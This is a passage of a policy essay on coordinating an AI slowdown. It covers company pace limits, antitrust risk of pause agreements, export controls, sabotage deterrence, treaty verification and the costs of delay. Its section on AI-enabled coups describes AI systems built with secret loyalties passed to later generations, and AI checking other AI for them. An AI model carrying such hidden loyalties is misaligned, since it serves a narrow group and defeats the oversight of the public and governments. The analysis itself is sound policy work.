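Another approach is to limit what a company does instead of what its models can do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Gan's common pace rule limits the last of these, but a tight limit would be easy to evade. His rule allows 0.06% of compute for capability research and 5% for safety. If a company secretly used a tenth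 of its safety compute for capability research, its capability research would have about nine times the compute the rule allows and, in Gan's model, the company would advance about three times as fast. Evaluators would have to tell safety research from capability research, and the two often look alike.

Waiting periods are simpler. An evaluator inside the company needs to know only when training ended and when the company began using the model for research. Amodei's proposed law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could start building its successor without human involvement. A 90-day wait would allow at most four such generations a year, however quickly each one trained, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26. But a wait doesn't limit how much more capable each generation is, so companies might respond by making bigger jumps. Combining a waiting period with a capability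 checkpoint looks more promising than limiting any single number.

### When slowing down counts as collusion

Agreeing on a limit could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. An agreement to delay new models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

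In his longer 2025 paper, Felstead worked through a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the others hear about the failure and pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once they have investigated the problem and met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the companies set this up:

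| Version | How companies come to pause | Legal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract with one another | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs separately with one auditor, who tells all of them when a model fails | In between |
| Pausing requirement | A law obliges them to | None |

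Felstead points out that a plaintiff could use the features that make a pause work as evidence of an agreement between the companies. These features include firm commitments, a duty to notify one another, ways to verify compliance, and consequences for cheating. Weakening them would reduce the legal risk, but it would also give companies less assurance that their rivals are pausing too.

Showing that the pause is for safety may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who aren't party to any of the transactions.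 But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

The current administration seems unlikely to lead an antitrust challenge to such agreements. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that White House economic adviser Ryan Baasch urged antitrust enforcers to be wary of intervening in AI because the industry is already so competitive, with models overtaking one another every week, which he called a blessing. He might take a different view of companies that agreed to stop competing this way. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue without federal support, as private plaintiffs have done in the class action that accuses four developers of agreeing to slow down.

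Amodei wants the government to provide limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, opposed the idea, arguing that a few commercially aligned companies would write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

Amodei and Altman can both be right, because they have different measures in mind. Companies can admit evaluators, publish their loss curves or delay their own models without an exemption, but they probably need some legal protection, though not necessarily a general exemption, before they can promise one another to stay below a limit. Felstead suggests that the federal agencies reissue their guidance on collaboration between competitors, which could explain when courts should judge a pause by the rule of reason. The agencies have opened an inquiry on the subject. He thinks the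 cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at certain thresholds, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Such a law would also bind companies that would never sign an agreement, but he considers it the least likely option in the near term.

### Pooling research, or merging

Companies face much less legal risk if they cooperate on safety without agreeing to slow down. Gan notes that American law already judges qualifying joint research ventures and standard-setting by the rule of reason. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, funds outside safety research and has an arrangement for sharing information. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They tested only models that were already public, although the most dangerous models may be unreleased ones.

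Felstead suggests that companies go further by reporting accidents and near misses to one another, sharing compute for safety work and building models together purely for testing. This would save effort and give smaller developers better safeguards. He also hopes that working together would make companies care more about each other's safety and reduce hostility between them. But the effect on the race may be small, because pooling research makes precautions easier without reducing what a company loses by coming second. A year after testing each other's models, Anthropic and OpenAI were competing in the run-up to what could be record share offerings.

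A merger changes that for the companies involved, since neither can lose to the other. The merged company could also slow down without making an agreement with a competitor. In Gan's model, going from three racing developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. (The model gives every developer the same compute, so it doesn't cover a merged company with twice as much as its remaining rival, which might have a longer lead and more time to spare.)

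But section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers that harm competition. A merger between two of today's leading AI companies would combine firms that investors value at more than a trillion dollars each, and officials who see their rivalry as beneficial would have little reason to allow it.

OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it, an arrangement that falls between cooperation and a merger. Felstead thinks OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. Helping the rival is legally riskier because the rival would have to consent, and the two companies would then have an agreement to restrict output.

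A merger or a promise of this kind does not restrain the companies outside it. Baasch counted at least five frontier developers in March, so if two of them merged, the new company would still have at least three competitors.

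## Agreements between states

A slowdown that covers only one country's companies leaves their foreign rivals free to continue. If all the American developers agreed to go slower, they would have less reason to fear one another, but they and their government might still fear China. In January 2026, Amodei thought a slowdown was hopeless for this reason, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and that he couldn't see any way to persuade them to stop.

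By September he had come to favour slowing down, and the last step of his plan was to coordinate with those same countries. The American government was less willing. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* A slowdown could also hurt the economy. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a projection that investment in AI will account for as much as 2.5% of American output next year.

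### Would China overtake a slower America?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that if American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would slow down too, because much of their speed comes from following the Americans. Many people assume instead that Chinese developers would keep their pace and take the lead. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that this alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, and that Chinese developers make up half of that through distillation. The remaining gap is close to the seven months that Epoch AI has measured.

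Followers have other advantages, such as being able to buy specialised training data far more cheaply a few months after the leading companies have paid full price. Followers lose these advantages if the leader stops producing anything new to copy.

ChinaTalk considered two kinds of American slowdown. If the government limited companies' compute or their use of AI in research, the United States would give up part of its lead, but probably not all of it. If it only required companies to delay releasing finished models, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to copy them, so the gap might stay the same or grow. On this view, the United States might not need China's agreement before regulating its own companies.

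This is a good argument for short delays. If China would be 13 or 14 months behind with nothing to copy, the United States could probably take the six-month pause in Bostrom's example and stay ahead. But Gan's common pace rule lengthens the takeoff period by more than four years, and nobody thinks the American lead is that long. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Amodei puts it at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. There is also little evidence on distillation. A government that expects China to overtake it will resist a slowdown even if that expectation is wrong.

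### What a government can do about a foreign rival

A government that wants its developers to have time for safety can try to widen their lead, threaten to sabotage dangerous projects abroad, or negotiate. In the 2013 race model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. The table compares how the three strategies affect the lead and enmity.

| Strategy | Effect on the lead | Effect on enmity | Main objection |
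| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widening the lead | Makes it longer | Probably raises it | The rival may attack, and the leader may not spend its lead on safety |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Makes it less useful | Probably raises it | A mistake could start a war |
| Negotiated restraint | Leaves it about the same | Lowers it, if both sides comply | Cheating is hard to detect |

### Widening the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for widening the US lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his argument that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it if safety required, for example by putting extra work into alignment while AI was improving very fast. The United States could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. Using the lead for safety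 in this way applies Bostrom's reasoning to a country. Many who favour this strategy also think it matters a great deal who wins. Amodei wrote in January that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", as Axios reported.

The main tools are export controls on advanced chips, measures against distillation, and security against theft. The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough estimate of the first two tools' effects. A 16-fold advantage in compute, or four doublings, corresponds to 13 months of lead, which is about three months per doubling if each adds the same amount. Controls that halved China's compute again would therefore add about three months to the lead, while ending distillation completely would add more than six.

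Ending distillation completely is unlikely. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers can still see the edits it makes to code on their machines and train on them.

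Theft is even harder to prevent. Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale. Only a company at level 5 could stop a well-resourced state that prioritized stealing its models.

American export policy has been inconsistent. The government has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

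Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes too much. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence first, and then either accept American terms or lose a conflict whose toll Americans could bear. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues saw little sign of this in an administration whose stated aim was "global AI dominance".

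They also point out that states have started wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking another nuclear power over data centres while superintelligence still sounds like science fiction, but think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over anyway, also produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

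The race model makes this strategy look better than it is, because a follower in the model can only race, while a real one can also attack. In the model, enmity can't exceed 1, so if it is already above 0.5, doubling the lead always makes the leader more careful, however hostile the follower becomes.

Amodei wants to combine a longer lead with an agreement. In his November essay, he called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, thinks these aims conflict. He cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which one possible outcome has the leader pausing while the follower sprints to catch up. Sinha reports that, in the model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the follower from sprinting, but having fewer chips does not. If so, showing Beijing evidence of dangerous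 incidents might do more to bring about an agreement than tighter export controls would.

The combination has drawn criticism in China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold China back with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had pointed out that Anthropic reportedly filed to go public only days before asking for the option to pause.

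### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares strike first. If one state's project came close to superintelligence, its rivals would disable it through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on its data centres, and because every state would expect this, none would try to build it.

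Deterrence through the threat of sabotage needs much less trust than a treaty. A state that expects a rival to dominate it has a strong reason to sabotage the rival's project, so the threat is believable. Hendrycks and his co-authors also thought that sabotage would cost a state far less than a massive investment in winning the race. If deterrence works, a rival's lead of a few months is less frightening, because the rival can't use it to reach superintelligence.

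Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most about escalation. Developers may use AI to find and fix flaws in their own security, and if cyberattacks stop working, states could stop a rival's project only with missiles. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a forbidden system there, and the rival might have nuclear weapons. Deterrence also works only if every government knows which systems are forbidden and believes that the others will enforce the ban. Even then it only buys time, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build the same systems without huge data centres.

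They don't reject the idea, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they can't tell which risk is greater. The delay might also give states time to negotiate.

Deterrence by sabotage doesn't require states to trust each other, but it still requires verification. A state that relies on it has to know as much about its rival's projects as a treaty inspector would, and has to find out by spying. If it can't tell a forbidden training run from an ordinary one, it may attack by mistake, whereas the same mistake by an inspector would only cause a diplomatic dispute.

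### Is racing in a state's own interest?

Negotiation is hopeless if each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examined the view that this is true of AGI, which depends on four assumptions:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- A state that controls AGI before its rivals do gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- Every other state's security depends on which state that is.
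- Some rival is already racing, or probably will.

They scored each outcome to show how their objections change a state's incentives. The scores are meant only to rank the outcomes within each row.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
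| Counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lowered the score for a mutual race because racing is so dangerous. A misaligned AI might take over, but they also list four possible catastrophes that better alignment research alone would not prevent. Someone could misuse an AI that works as intended. A state could start a preventive war. A series of rapid disruptions could bring down a society, or people could gradually hand power to AI systems because their competitors were doing so. Preventing these takes laws, diplomacy and public debate, which can't speed up as much as research can.

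A race also makes the alignment problem harder to solve. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose much of their value, because a state that finds a danger can't stop without falling behind its rivals.

They also object that winning the race may not let a state dominate its rivals. A state whose AI is at level 30 on some scale of capability might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival that is falling behind can also steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. Very fast self-improvement might widen the gap, but the faster it goes, the more likely it is that nobody will control the result.

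With this objection included, racing is no better than holding back if the rival also holds back. But racing is still better if the rival races, so a state has no reason to prefer holding back. That changes only in the bottom row, where successful cooperation is worth more than winning. A state then wants to hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will do the same (the threshold is one third if the scores are taken literally). The case against racing therefore depends on agreements that work.

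In the bottom row, where the rival is certain to race, racing is still the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they think it's unrealistic. No state is certain to race, and a state that races makes its rivals more likely to do so. Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. Even so, officials may still choose to race. Hendrycks and his co-authors warned that some, like the Cold Warriors who said "better dead than Red", might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

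### Amodei's ladder

Amodei's September essay describes four levels of agreement that democratic and authoritarian governments might reach. AP listed them, from the easiest to the hardest:

- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or letting users make them
- testing of models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body
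- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
- a general slowdown or pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development

The two easier levels would do little to slow a race, because developers could still develop unreleased systems as fast as they liked. This is partly why those levels are easier.

Amodei thinks a speed limit would have much smaller drawbacks than people expect. He wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" "gives up relatively little strategic advantage" and could make AI much safer. He compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

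A speed limit on AI progress would shrink the leader's advantage in capability, even if its lead in time stayed the same. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China, and self-improving AI makes a year's worth of today's progress every month. The lead is then worth seven years of today's progress, which might be enough to dominate China. If a speed limit allows only three months' worth of progress per month, the same lead is worth 21 months, a quarter as much.

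A leader that wants security and a commercial advantage would therefore give up little by accepting a speed limit, while one that wants dominance would give up a lot. The limit would appeal to China mainly because a smaller gap would leave it with less to fear from coming second. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he would see the limit as a large sacrifice.

The comparison with missiles is imperfect because governments in the Cold War had a rough idea of how many missiles they needed to deter an attack, while nobody knows how far behind in AI a country can safely be.

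### What inspectors could check

Arms control treaties have tended to limit weapons and tests that the other side can detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because, as The New Indian Express notes, other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. Later treaties capped missiles, which satellites could count. Training runs are harder to detect than missile silos, as EM360Tech points out, because developers can train a frontier model with the same chips and data centres they use for ordinary AI work.

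Some parts of AI development are still much easier to check than others:

| What inspectors want to know | How they could find out | What a treaty could then limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many advanced chips a country has | Factory and sales records, counts in data centres | Total compute |
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, electricity use | Undeclared sites |
| What the chips are doing | Inspectors on site, computer logs | Training runs, waiting periods |
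| What unreleased models can do | Evaluators inside companies | Capability |
| Which new algorithms developers have found | Informants and spies | Very little |

The most useful checks are also the most intrusive, because inspectors who see what the chips are doing may learn valuable secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider how to verify a country's compliance while revealing as little else as possible to be a central research problem. They also note a lack of concrete proposals for punishing violations, beyond severe economic sanctions.

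### How quickly they would need to catch a cheat

Inspectors only need to catch a violation before the violator has gained much. Suppose China is seven months behind and secretly breaks a speed limit that the United States obeys. The table shows how long China would take to catch up. It uses Gan's assumption that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress, and generously assumes that China could match America's full speed with fewer chips and less to copy.

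| Agreed speed, as a share of full speed | China ignores the limit completely | China secretly adds a tenth of the compute it would use at full speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 28 months | 110 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 76 months |
| 25% | 9 months | 46 months |
| 0% (a complete pause) | 7 months | 22 months |

Inspectors have much longer to discover a breach of a mild speed limit than of a pause, which is another reason for governments to try a speed limit first. Inspectors also don't need to find every chip. If they can account for nine tenths of the compute, anyone using the hidden tenth would take nearly two years to close the gap, even during a complete pause.

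These times would shrink if AI sped up research. At ten times today's full speed, a country that ignored a pause completely would make up seven months of today's progress in about three weeks. Inspectors would have very little time to notice, so governments would need working inspections before AI research accelerates that much.

China would have more reason than the United States to worry about hidden compute. American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese developers, so if they hid a tenth of it, the hidden part would be about 1.6 times the Chinese developers' total. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States might therefore not be enough for China.

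Any treaty based on counting chips will also weaken over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. Such a treaty could allow years for safety research, but it probably would not limit development permanently.

### A joint project, and the Baruch Plan

States could close their separate projects and develop superintelligence together, instead of inspecting each other's projects. This would remove the foreign rival. Rendall and colleagues compare such proposals to the 1946 American plans for international control of atomic energy, and think the proposals face some of the same obstacles.

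The 1946 plans began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of its report, which appeared in March 1946. The committee didn't think inspection would be enough, because a country could use much of the same equipment for power stations and bombs. It proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce material for a bomb. Inspectors would then not have to work out what a national plant was for, because having one would break the rules. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have some warning and plants of their own.

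President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the United Nations with a plan based on this report. In his speech on 14 June 1946, Baruch added that punishment for breaking the rules must be certain, and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the system of control was working.

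Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. He also refused to give up the veto. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

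The two governments disagreed mainly about who should give something up first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and abandon its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up its bombs with no reliable way to check whether other countries were making them. This is the commitment problem again, which better wording would not have solved. The Soviet Union also expected America's friends to outvote it in the new authority. Stalin's bomb project was already well under way, and he might have rejected any plan that would have ended it.

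In a joint AI project, each side would likewise want the other to open its data centres or hand over its models first. In some ways the prospects are better than in 1946. Both countries already have advanced AI, so neither would be giving up its only chance to get it. An uncontrolled superintelligence would also endanger the country that built it, whereas the American bombs of 1946 mainly threatened other countries. But a thief can copy an AI model far more easily than a uranium plant, and private companies own the most advanced systems.

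Even without a joint project, states could apply an idea from the Acheson–Lilienthal report and agree that every data centre above a certain size must be under international supervision. Any large unsupervised data centre would then be a violation, whatever it was doing, so inspectors could look for buildings instead of trying to work out what the chips were computing.

Rendall and colleagues think joint research on safety might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing AI safety methods in the same way would do little to help a rival catch up, and would reduce the danger if the rival built superintelligence first.

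### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have not yet agreed on anything as demanding as a speed limit on AI development. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps. The hotline wouldn't slow AI development, but it could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It could also give both governments evidence that might make them more afraid of a catastrophe.

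Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, don't expect a formal treaty. Jeremie Harris told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that one is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI accident that kills many people. The United States would then need to verify that China had stopped, and Harris said the technology to do this with confidence doesn't exist yet. An emergency deal would have to rely on whatever verification methods were ready at the time, so governments have reason to develop them now, even if they don't intend to slow down yet.

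## How reducing competition could do harm

Competition also stops any one developer from becoming too powerful and brings useful technology sooner. The main objections to weakening it are that power would become more concentrated, that people would die waiting for that technology, that a clumsy pause could leave the world worse off, and that the companies asking for a slowdown may mostly be protecting themselves.

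### Rivals keep one another in check

In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom granted that closer competition makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. He quoted Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, who had argued in 2015 that if everyone has AI powers, no small group can have "AI superpower".

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI that can do all of these jobs could remove that check in several ways:

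- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
- A company's chief executive could have its AI systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation. That generation would build it into the one after, until the army was using systems with the same loyalty.
- A few people could keep for themselves AI that is far better at hacking, weapons design and strategy than anything others have.

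A single dominant project makes the last two more dangerous. Nobody outside it would know enough to check its systems for secret loyalties, and if the project used its own AI to check, that AI might share them. The government and the army would depend on one supplier, so one hidden flaw could affect everything they used. With several projects of similar ability, one developer's systems could monitor another's. A project without competitors also has less commercial reason to give others access to its best systems.

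Even a short lead might be enough for a coup. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A leader four months ahead would then have an advantage like that of ChatGPT over GPT-2. This is a serious problem for the argument that a leader needs time to spare, because an ambitious developer could use that time to prepare a coup instead of stopping for safety work.

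Bostrom nonetheless thought that closer competition was probably worse overall for humanity's survival. One reason, raised in his 2017 talk, is that attack might become much easier than defence. If anyone could cheaply engineer a devastating microorganism and nobody could afford to guard against it, someone would eventually release it, probably sooner if more independent groups had the technology. Preventing this might take what he calls a singleton, a world order that can solve its major coordination problems. A singleton could be a dictatorship or an arrangement in which many people have a say.

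He also doubted that competing AI systems would protect people by restraining one another. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. If developers use similar methods, their systems may also all have the same flaw.

Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and guard its models better against theft. But they advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They also think executives or officials could seize power even if there were several similar companies, so competition alone is not enough protection. Once AI does the research, a company no longer has to give many employees access to its best models.

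Developers can avoid much of this conflict by slowing down without merging. A merger or a national project removes independent developers, and widening one developer's lead leaves the others too weak to restrain it. A common pace rule preserves all the independent developers and, like a speed limit between states, makes any lead less valuable. Evaluators inside each company, shared safety methods and shareholdings in one another's companies also leave the number of developers unchanged.

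If a government does create a single project, Davidson and colleagues want legislators and courts to oversee it, several companies to sell access to the systems it trains, and no official to be able to make major decisions alone. These safeguards would help, but a leader could later try to remove them, which would be easier than getting rid of separate companies with their own staff and data centres.

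### What waiting costs

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom argued that a successful superintelligence could prevent most deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. At his figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 31 million people would die during a six-month pause, and about 264 million would die during the 51 months that Gan's common pace rule adds to the takeoff period.

These deaths can be compared with the extinction risk that waiting removes. At the present death rate, a year's delay harms people alive today about as much as an extra 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. This assumes that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths at once, which favors the case for haste. By this estimate, a six-month pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.4 points, and Gan's rule is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 3 points.

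In Gan's main example, the rule lowers the risk of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, so it is easily worth the delay if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Someone who thinks the total risk is only 2% could not justify such a long delay for the sake of people alive today, but could justify a six-month pause that removed a fifth of the risk.

Waiting harms some people much more than others. A healthy 20-year-old will probably live through a five-year delay, while many people who are old or seriously ill will not. Bostrom adds that people with hard lives have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch. But few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long. In his models, accounting for this reluctance to gamble makes the best delay only somewhat longer.

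Medical progress could make waiting much safer. Bostrom calculates that if people knew ageing would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, they could wait 50 years at a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting carries today. But waiting could become more dangerous if AI short of superintelligence makes it easier to build biological weapons or start wars.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, attacked the paper in his essay *Full speed ahead!*, objecting that Bostrom had left out future generations, people's actual preferences and any mention of consent.

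The first omission has a large effect on the answer. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 20% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a fifth of the population. But if a fifth of the population died, the survivors could rebuild and have descendants, so anyone who cares even a little about the future should think the 20% chance of extinction is worse. Bostrom has estimated that 10<sup>16</sup> people could yet live on Earth. If they all count, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 10 billion lives lost on average, which is more than the number of people alive today, and delaying a year would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk only a tiny amount.

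Bostrom acknowledged this limitation in a note introducing the paper online, where he wrote that the analysis for future generations "might never get done". The paper also warns that its results alone don't support any particular policy. Häggström replied that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this half first, when policymakers might act on it. That seems a fair criticism of Bostrom's priorities, but it doesn't show that the calculation for existing people is wrong. Häggström has come to see appeals to the distant future as unnecessary, since he thinks the danger to people alive now is already unacceptable.

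Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the companies, the driver asks the passengers first. Häggström accepts that AI companies can't ask everyone, because giving each person a veto would prohibit almost any large project. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He also warns against judging each new model separately. If every release had a 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity would probably not survive 35 of them.

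But people who are old or ill haven't consented to wait either, and a fair vote would have to include them. Voters could later reverse a decision to wait, although that wouldn't help anyone who had died in the meantime. They couldn't reverse human extinction, which is a good reason to require broader consent for launching superintelligence than for delaying it.

Most people who want a slowdown also want less delay than these calculations suggest. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who signed the employees' joint statement in July. Ball said that most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Amodei likewise wrote in his September essay, covered by Cheng (2026) in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, that "progress will still seem fast". Under such a slowdown, new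 medicines would arrive later than in an all-out race but sooner than at the present pace.

People could also keep using and adapting existing models during a pause. Guthmann (2026) asked in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* what share of AI's benefits the world would lose if only frontier training stopped, and had found no great analysis of this. Some of the delay would be useful for reasons besides safety. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* gives the example of AI replacing 90% of white-collar jobs within ten years. If that happened too suddenly, it could cause riots or even civil war, and a slower transition would give people more time to adapt.

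### Pauses that backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The table gives seven of the most serious, with ways to make each less likely.

| What goes wrong | Why it does harm | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pause comes too early | People think it was pointless and refuse a later one | Start it when AI reaches a certain capability, not on a fixed date |
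| Development moves elsewhere or underground | Less careful developers take the lead | Include everyone who could catch up, or keep the pause shorter than the lead |
| Military projects are exempt | Work becomes more secret and more focused on weapons, and a coup becomes easier | Apply the same limits to state projects |
| Some countries cheat | Secret projects get ahead, or accusations lead to conflict | Limit only what inspectors can check |
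| Computing power builds up | AI advances in a sudden jump when the pause ends | Slow down instead of stopping, or pause late |
| Enforcement needs heavy surveillance | Governments gain tools for repression | Inspect large data centres, not everyone's computers |
| The pause never ends | People never get the benefits of superintelligence | Set an end date that governments must vote to extend |

In Gan's model, computing power that builds up during a pause could make the later takeoff much faster. Suppose developers stop capability research for two years at the start of the takeoff period, while their compute keeps doubling every six months. They then restart with 16 times as much compute. By his formula, the whole takeoff then takes about 6.5 months instead of 18, so the two-year pause delays superintelligence by only about a year.

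In Gan's model, the danger would still fall because safety research continues during the pause. But Gan assumes that researchers learn as much from old systems as from new ones. If they learn most from the newest systems, as Bostrom expects, they would have only about a third as long to study each new level of capability. A pause at the end avoids most of this problem because fewer levels remain by then.

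Several of Bostrom's other items are reasons a pause might fail, not reasons it might make things worse. In Gan's model, one developer slowing down alone still lowers the risk, so a pause that some developers ignore can be better than none. Such a pause is worse than none only if the developers who ignore it are much more reckless than those who obey it.

Bostrom also worries that the public will stop believing warnings if nobody heeds a call for a pause and no catastrophe follows. The 2023 open letter is a partial test of this. No developer paused and no catastrophe followed, yet by September 2026 the heads of several leading companies wanted to slow down.

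Who imposes a pause determines which of these problems it has. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use up its lead by pausing. This needs no regulator or inspectors, and it ends when a rival catches up. If the danger is clear by then, the rival might agree to stop too. But today's short leads leave little time for such a pause.

A government moratorium can last longer, but brings more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and abuse of power by those in office. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it results from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. An international ban could also cover military projects. If states enforced it strictly, development would stop everywhere, so the ban might never end. Under weaker enforcement, the least cooperative states would continue developing AI.

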